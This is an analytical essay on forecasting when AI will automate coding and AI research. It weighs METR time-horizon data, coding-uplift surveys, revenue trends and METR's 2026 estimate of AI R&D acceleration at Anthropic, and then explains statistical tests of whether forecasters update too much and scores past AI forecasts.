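METR's time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take humans. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still considered it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo had just shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon at 80% success that he thought an AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

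The change of target affects the forecast date less than one might expect. METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview in the spring. If a working year has 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is 9.3 doublings away, which would take 37 months if each doubling takes 4 months. At the same rate, a three-year horizon would take 44 months and a one-month horizon would take 23 months.

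Nobody knows which of these targets is right, and the AI Futures Project admitted in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that none of them may be, since perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to AC. An AI could finish long, self-contained tasks and still be unable to replace a team that has to decide what to build. The group's other concern was that people strongly disagree about whether the doublings will get faster. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a one-year horizon arrives in 25 months instead of 37, and a few years of noisy data can't rule out that speedup.

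The current value is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the recent rate. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. METR can't set an upper limit on a model's ability without tasks that the model fails, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. Without them, it's hard to tell a real acceleration from a statistical artefact.

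Increasing the time a task takes humans by the same multiple may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to the years when AI time horizons were growing through this easier range will probably overestimate the pace of later progress.

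METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Longer tasks help measure the newest models, but they don't settle which horizon would amount to AC.

### Coding uplift

In August the AI Futures Project switched to coding uplift as its preferred indicator, because there is less uncertainty about what level corresponds to AC. An uplift of 1x means no speed-up, so the group extrapolates the gain (uplift minus one). The 21-month wait calculated earlier from Kokotajlo's August inputs puts AC in May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, then all three together.

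| Case | Uplift now | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift at AC | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Less uplift now | 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Almost no uplift now | 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| More uplift now | 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Faster doubling | 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
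| Slower doubling | 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Lower bar for AC | 2x | 5 months | 10x | 16 months | December 2027 |
| Higher bar for AC | 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| All inputs fast | 4x | 3.6 months | 10x | 6 months | February 2027 |
| All inputs slow | 1.2x | 8 months | 32x | 58 months | June 2031 |

Raising the threshold for AC from 10x to 32x changes the date by only nine months. The present uplift affects the date far more, and it should be the easiest of the three to measure.

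The measurements differ widely. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4x. Depending on which figure is combined with Kokotajlo's other inputs, AC could come in September 2027 or April 2030.

There are reasons to distrust both. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. People may also count time saved on tasks they would not otherwise have done. But METR thinks its own figure is too low, because many developers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI, and AI probably helps those developers most.

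Exaggeration in the surveys distorts the doubling time less. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the reported gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. If employees always report three times the true gain, the true gain also grew twelvefold and the doubling time is right. Exaggeration distorts the doubling time only if it grew over those months, which could happen as enthusiasm for AI spreads through a company. Seven months is also a short period, and it includes the arrival of Mythos, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. The AI Futures Project's correction for Mythos lengthened the doubling time from about 2 months to about 3.5.

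### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest indicator to measure, and it depends on customers finding AI useful in real work. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

The revenue target is mostly guesswork, since nobody knows what a company with AC would earn. If revenue grows sixfold each year, a tenfold error in that target moves the date by about 15 months. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

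AI companies' combined revenue growth can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth was bound to rise as Anthropic's share did. For example, if one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it makes up most of the total.

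### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The biggest forecast changes of 2026 came from a direct estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

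METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

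METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

The estimate depends a lot on the analysis. Other reasonable choices give 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from other companies gives 1.4x. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4x result. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

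Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in pace before or after. The unreleased internal models rule that out, but they don't rule out a mixture of a jump and a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well. Forecast dates depend heavily on the split between the two, because a jump worth six months of progress brings every milestone six months closer just once, while a doubled pace halves every remaining wait.

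Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Lorica notes that METR itself couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

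Anthropic's earlier statements count against the suspicion that it exaggerated its progress because it had just sold shares to the public. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

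### From twice the pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues used METR's two figures, a doubled pace and an 80% share of that speedup for AI, to infer that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same answer, $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$.

This was unlikely under their model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the earliest dates, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November 2026 was less than 4%. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15x to 1.3x.

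Speeding up overall progress 1.7x requires much more than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Researchers speed up only the algorithms, so algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. (That range fits a normal share of progress for algorithms of between two thirds and a half.)
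2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiments}}$. With no extra computing power for experiments, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for doubt about AI's contribution by using 2 to 3 instead of 2.5 to 3, which gives 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the speed-up needed to sustain it may be about 10x.

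Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12x. If coding uplift were 10x in November, and Kokotajlo's other August values still held, AC would be about five months away.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive. One extrapolates research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Another keeps only the AI Futures Model's simulated histories that match METR's estimate. A third uses a toy model by Tom Davidson, who writes for Forethought.

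| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertain inputs |
| Extrapolating employees' own estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the extra uplift from each ECI point | December 2027, or July 2027 if all the automation came in the past year |
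| Davidson's toy model, if software can improve itself without more hardware | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only histories with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

Several of these methods leave out further feedback from automation, so their dates could be too late. But nearly all of them draw on data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

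The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. Filtering the model keeps only a few unusual histories, which is reasonable if the model is sound and the real world is unusual. But if the observation was surprising because the model is wrong, the histories it keeps may be no better a guide than the ones it discards. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

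The last row of the table shows how much the forecast depends on estimates of the recent speed-up. If the speed-up rose from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November, the gain above 1x grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5 times, in six months. If the gain kept growing at that rate, AI progress would be almost 10 times as fast by November 2027. If the May figure was really 1.4x, the same calculation gives about 3x. METR's uncertainty about the current speed-up is much larger than the difference between 1.2x and 1.4x.

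### Whether research can outrun its bottlenecks

In the July 2026 interview, Ord argued that coding may not be what holds AI research back, because researchers also have to choose experiments, notice which conceptual problems matter, and invent new architectures. Current models may be able to drive progress if it comes mostly from many small, checkable improvements. But if progress depends on rare ideas, such as the original idea of building AI from networks of artificial neurons, current models haven't shown that they can come up with them.

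The arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding 20 times as fast. The whole job becomes only

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/20} \approx 1.9$$

times as fast, and even instant coding couldn't more than double it. Thomas Kwa of METR made a related point about companies that measure their progress by lines of code. Cheap code lets people test more ideas, including many that weren't worth testing before, so research can speed up much less than coding does. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

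The same arithmetic makes it hard to accept both Ord's view and Cotra's figure. To make research labour 10 times as fast, AI has to speed up at least 90% of the work. Either AI at Anthropic already helps a lot with the parts that Ord thinks it can't do, or it has sped up progress by much less than METR estimates.

The direct evidence on judgement is mixed. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did less well in METR's newer tests. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash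 Kapoor said this was unsurprising.

Ord attributes the difference to how companies train models. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times, and a program can check each answer. Most skills can't be checked this way. For example, an AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one by the same method.

Ord also expects the inputs to grow more slowly. Some of the recent growth in computing power came from increases in spending and from switching existing chip production to AI, neither of which can continue indefinitely. The supply of human writing to train on is also limited, since each year's new books and papers add little to what already exists.

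In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) replies to the bottleneck argument by dividing the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's estimate is strong evidence for the first link. For the second, doubling the pace without extra computing power rules out a view Davidson has heard from economists, that a shortage of experiments would stop AI from speeding up research much at all. A shortage could still begin later, which Davidson always found more plausible. If AI didn't cause the recent acceleration, progress must have needed less effort than expected, which strengthens the third link.

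Davidson therefore thought it much more likely than before that AI would soon automate its own research, but only moderately more likely that an explosion of progress would follow. Six days later, Davidson revised the text to add the condition that METR's report be taken at face value. Ord gave the interview four months before METR published its estimate, so he wasn't rejecting that estimate. His point that nobody knows how many more abilities AI will turn out to lack also applies to the new evidence, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks.

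### Benchmarks and real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the best quantitative case for later dates since METR's assessment. It compares forecasts with what OpenAI and Google report about AI doing real work inside those companies. On 1 September, an extrapolation from ECI scores implied that the best AI could complete tasks that take 26.7 hours with 80% success. OpenAI's central estimate of this time horizon for its own internal tasks was about 12 minutes, and Google's was about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated figure was 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

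Other figures from OpenAI are consistent with this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Agents this uneven could save researchers a lot of time and still be far from replacing them.

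Naam's ratios have a fairly modest effect on dates despite their size. If the real horizon is 133 times shorter than the benchmark one and both double every 4 months, real work lags by about seven doublings, or 28 months, which would move a 2027 forecast to 2029 or 2030. If the real horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark one, that would matter much more than the gap, because the lag would keep increasing. The evidence for slower growth covers only about four months at one company.

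Naam also lists three replies from critics: ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last could matter a lot. If 15% of real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information, an AI needs 94% success on the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. OpenAI's agents seem to go from 80% success on tasks of around 12 minutes to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. This slow decline suggests that length isn't the main cause of failure. But human workers often have to deal with missing information, so an AI that can't isn't ready to replace them.

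METR's assessment doesn't refute Naam's argument, since it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. But Naam can't rule out that Anthropic is different, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

OpenAI's plans are less ambitious than the AI Futures Project's forecast. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. That is an easier milestone than SAR, but the target date is later than when Lifland and colleagues expect SAR. However, companies sometimes beat their targets, and OpenAI set this one a year before that announcement.

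### How much to change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a surprising measurement should change someone's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that you give a 20% chance to self-accelerating progress, in which AI's help with research makes progress keep speeding up. You think the chance of a 1.7x speed-up by now was 40% if that hypothesis is right and 4% if it's wrong, the latter being roughly the figure that surprised the AI Futures Project.

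If you knew for certain that the speed-up was 1.7x, the likelihood ratio would be 40% divided by 4%, or 10. Your probability would rise to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.04} = 71\%.$$

But you have only a report of 1.7x. Suppose an investigation like METR's reports 1.7x 80% of the time when that figure is correct and 10% of the time when it isn't. The chance of such a report is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 38\%$ if progress is self-accelerating and $0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.1 = 12.8\%$ if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 3, and your probability that progress is self-accelerating rises to only 43%.

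A false-alarm rate of 10% matters so much because a true 1.7x speed-up was unlikely to begin with. You gave it about an 11% chance before the report, and the report raises that only to about 50%. The next table gives the results for other starting probabilities and a higher false-alarm rate.

| Starting probability of self-accelerating progress | If 1.7x is certain | If false alarms happen 10% of the time | If false alarms happen 30% of the time |
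|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 14% | 8% |
| 20% | 71% | 43% | 28% |
| 50% | 91% | 75% | 61% |

The redactions and the dependence on one company are reasons to use a higher false-alarm rate, but METR's access to data that outsiders can't see is a reason to use a lower one. Even if the 1.7x speed-up on well-specified tasks is real, the gap between benchmarks and jobs would still leave the date of AGI in doubt.

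To turn these probabilities into dates, you need a forecast for each hypothesis. Suppose you give SAR an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if progress is self-accelerating and 15% if it isn't. Your overall probability was 28% before the report. It rises to 33% with the 30% false-alarm rate, 43% with the 10% rate, and 61% if you treat the speed-up as certain. On these assumptions, METR's evidence justifies earlier dates even if you have serious doubts about it. To be as confident in 2027 as Lifland and colleagues, you need either more trust in the measurement or a higher starting probability.

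People who had followed Anthropic's earlier publications should change their forecasts less, because METR's estimate partly repeats them. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. An earlier card, for a Haiku model, had put the rise in the pace of AECI at about 1.7x, which newer internal models raised to 1.9x. Mowshowitz had already moved to earlier dates and made only minor changes in November. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

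## Testing whether forecasters update too much or too little

Mowshowitz barely changed his forecast in November, while Lifland and his colleagues brought theirs forward sharply after reading the same METR estimate. Both reactions could be reasonable, because the forecasters started with different expectations. You have to look at more than one change to judge whether someone updates their forecasts by the right amount.

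Two kinds of test can help show whether forecasters update too much or too little. A coherence test compares a forecaster's successive probabilities, so you can run it without knowing when AGI will arrive. An accuracy test compares old forecasts with what later happened. Neither is enough alone. For example, someone who ignored all news about AI could look perfectly coherent and still be badly wrong.

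### Updates you could have predicted

Coherence tests rely on the martingale property, the rule that a rational forecaster's expected future probability equals their current one. If you expect your probability of AGI by a fixed date to be higher next year, on average, you have a reason to raise it now.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that people break this rule whenever a better AI comes out. In an essay written soon after GPT-4's release, he describes people who try the model, are impressed, and become much more worried about an AI catastrophe. That makes sense for anyone who didn't expect AI to improve so fast. But people can predict now that AI will get a lot better, so they shouldn't need to see the better models before they start to worry. The same reasoning applies to timelines.

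Carlsmith thinks the mistake often comes from a gap between what people believe on reflection and what feels real to them. He caught himself making it over a paper in which researchers put 25 AI agents into a simulated town, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. The paper shifted his gut feeling about whether we live in a simulation, even though a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that someone would build such a town.

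You can calculate the most that an expected event should change your forecast. If you were 90% sure that the next model would pass some test, seeing it pass can raise your probability of anything else by at most a ninth of its previous value, for example from 36% to 40%. A forecaster who goes from 36% to 60% after a result they called nearly certain made a mistake either in their earlier forecasts or in their update.

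A similar limit applies to large changes over any period. You should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If your probability is $p$ and has a chance $q$ of someday reaching $kp$, then $p$ must be at least $q \times kp$, because your probability can't fall below zero in the other cases. So $q$ can't be more than $1/k$.

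Lifland's history shows that this limit is a weak test of a single forecaster. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021 and 2032 by the end of 2024. If he gave AGI by 2032 a 10% chance in 2021 (a guess, for illustration), his probability rose fivefold, to 50%, in three years. A rational forecaster has at most a 20% chance of such a rise, which is low but not low enough to be strong evidence that he updated badly. Many other forecasters moved the same way over those years, but they were all reacting to the same news, so their moves add less evidence than they seem to.

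As with the cable installer, you can sometimes predict the direction of your next change without breaking the rule. Carlsmith accepts this but points out that such changes can't be very large. Suppose you think AI has an 80% chance of automating coding by 2030, and that AGI by 2032 has a 25% chance if that happens and no chance otherwise. Your probability of AGI by 2032 is 20% today, and it will most likely rise, but only to 25%.

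Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect their forecasts to move towards whatever they now believe is true. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance should expect that figure to drift down as the years pass, with a small chance of a big jump. A sceptic whose estimate keeps rising year after year should wonder why. But Carlsmith also thinks that if you said 0.1% last year and now believe 10%, it is better to say "oops" and use the 10% than to defend the old number for the sake of consistency.

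The AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Its medians had moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. You would hope to see changes in both directions from people who follow the martingale property, but a forecaster can also change direction too often.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a way to measure whether people change their minds too much. The measure is based on the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. A forecaster who keeps making large changes but stays as unsure as ever is probably reacting to noise.

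One test measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as $p(1-p)$. This is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever evidence comes in.

An example from their paper shows the two sides balancing. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and you forecast the probability of two heads.

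| Tosses | Your probabilities | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so movement averages 3/16. Your uncertainty starts at $0.25 \times 0.75$, also 3/16, and always ends at zero.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a change from $p$ to $p'$, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

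$$(p' - p)^2 - [\,p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\,] = (2p - 1)(p - p').$$

The martingale property makes the expected value of $p - p'$ zero, so the expected value of the whole expression is zero too. The right-hand side is positive when a forecaster above 50% moves down or one below 50% moves up, so a positive average means that the forecaster moves back towards 50% too often.

Now take a forecaster who answers the question "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2030?" four times, with 50%, 35%, 55% and 70%.

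| Change | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 35% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 35% to 55% | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| 55% to 70% | 0.0225 | 0.0375 | −0.015 |
| Total | 0.085 | 0.04 | 0.045 |

The forecaster moved about twice as much as the fall in uncertainty justifies. All of the excess comes from the middle change, which took them back across 50% and left them less sure than before. The opening change adds none because it started at exactly 50%, and the test never measures excess in a change from that point, whatever its size or direction.

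### How little one series can show

This forecaster may have done nothing wrong. Movement and the reduction in uncertainty have to match only on average, over all the ways the evidence might have turned out, so any one history can differ a lot from the average. In the coin example, half of the sequences have more movement than the average, even though the person who followed them made no mistakes.

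Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement in a single series of forecasts would be suspicious. If a series starts at 50%, its movement should average 0.25 by the time the answer is known. Movement can't be negative, so it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Otherwise, those cases alone would push the average above 0.25. With harder arguments, they lower this cutoff to 2.69 and then to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests the true figure is nearer 1.31.

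The example's movement of 0.085 is far below all of these cutoffs. A forecaster who swung between 35% and 55% every three months would add 0.04 of movement each time, and would need 13 years to pass the cutoff of 2.07 and more than eight to pass 1.31. A question about 2030 will close long before then, so a forecaster can look very erratic on one question without failing the test.

Showing that someone moves too little is even harder. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% for AGI within five years, thinks the hazard is the same every month, and AGI does not arrive. The probability falls from 50% to zero in 60 small steps. Total movement is only about 0.004, while uncertainty falls by 0.25, yet every step was correct. Augenblick and Rabin prove that low movement in a single series, however low, cannot count against a forecaster.

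The test is useful only with many questions. One rule of thumb is to rely on it only when total movement is at least 3, which takes about a dozen resolved questions that started at 50%, or more than 30 that started at 10%. The questions also have to be independent. Questions about AGI by 2028, by 2029 and by 2030 would count as little more than one, since the same news moves all three forecasts.

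Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' gain in certainty justified. People who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so overreaction seems to be a stable habit of particular people. Careless reporting can't easily explain the excess, because someone who really believed 50% would have to report anything from about 25% to 75% to produce that much by chance. In sports bets on a large betting exchange, by contrast, price movement nearly matched the reduction in uncertainty once the economists had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

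We don't know whether AGI forecasters also over-react by 20%. Geopolitical forecasters get regular practice because their questions close within months, but no question about the arrival of AGI has ever resolved to yes. Still, the finding is a reason to be a little suspicious of anyone whose probability jumps with every new model and falls back a few months later.

### Why a chart of medians shows so little

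Most AGI forecasters publish a date, and a series of dates is much harder to test than a series of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some rational forecaster. Their test works on probabilities because these must stay between 0 and 1, which gives a fixed scale for judging the size of a change. A four-year change in an expected date could be large or small, depending on how far the date might have moved.

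Suppose a forecaster's mean date for AGI is 2035. Next month's news has a 99% chance of moving it to 2031 and a 1% chance of revealing a fundamental obstacle that would move it to 2431. The forecaster is coherent, because the average of the possible new dates, weighted by probability, is still 2035. But an observer will almost certainly see the date move four years earlier, and may well complain that the move was predictable.

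AGI can't arrive in the past, which limits how often a rational forecaster's mean estimate of its arrival date could swing back to much later. A few such swings wouldn't be suspicious, but dozens would be.

The charts usually show medians, which are worse for this purpose because they don't have to follow the martingale property. For example, a forecaster might think AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2050, which makes the median 2030. An experiment has a 75% chance of raising the probability of 2030 to 80% and a 25% chance of ruling 2030 out. The average future probability of 2030 is still 60%, as the martingale property requires. But the average future median is 2035, so the forecaster can rationally expect the median to rise by five years on average.

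Medians can also exaggerate a change. If the same forecaster lowered their probability for 2030 from 51% to 49%, a chart of their median would show a jump of 20 years, even though they had hardly changed their mind.

The test also requires the variance of the forecast. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected movement of a mean, again in squared changes, equals the expected reduction in variance. Lifland's median for TED-AI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026 and back to about mid-2033 in April 2026. Treating those medians as means gives a rough movement of $4^2 + 1.5^2$, or about 18. By comparison, a standard deviation of 10 years would mean a variance of 100, and Lifland is probably less certain than that, since his August interval for AC was 43 years wide. His changes are small for someone so unsure about the date, though they look large on a chart.

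Readers can't tell from a chart of medians alone whether a forecaster overreacts. The easiest remedy is for forecasters to publish the probability of AGI by the same fixed years in every update, so that readers can add up the changes themselves.

### How forecasts made since 2022 turned out

Scoring forecasts against events gives clearer results. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament about threats to humanity. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI.

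| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

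All four results were well above what most participants expected. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured a small fraction of what either group had predicted.

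Later forecasts of AI progress were also mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed his own record and other people's in October. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
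| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panelists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most panelists: 4% | 5.7% |

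The largest surprise was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. 新智元's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it and had the answer about 88 hours after the first one started. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line. By mid-November, outside experts had also finished reviewing OpenAI's solution to half of a second Millennium problem.

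The researchers' median was 28 years too late, but how surprised they should have been depends on how much probability they gave to early dates. A researcher with a median of 2054 might have given 2026 a 1% chance or a 15% chance. Todd's forecast is easier to score. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, and now calls that "woefully off". He had assumed there would be a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

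One large group predicted AI's technical progress in 2025 quite well, so Todd's title is slightly overstated. The research group Epoch AI scored 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, around the start of that year. Many of them also gave 80% intervals, so we can check whether their ranges were too narrow or too wide.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
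|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
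| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

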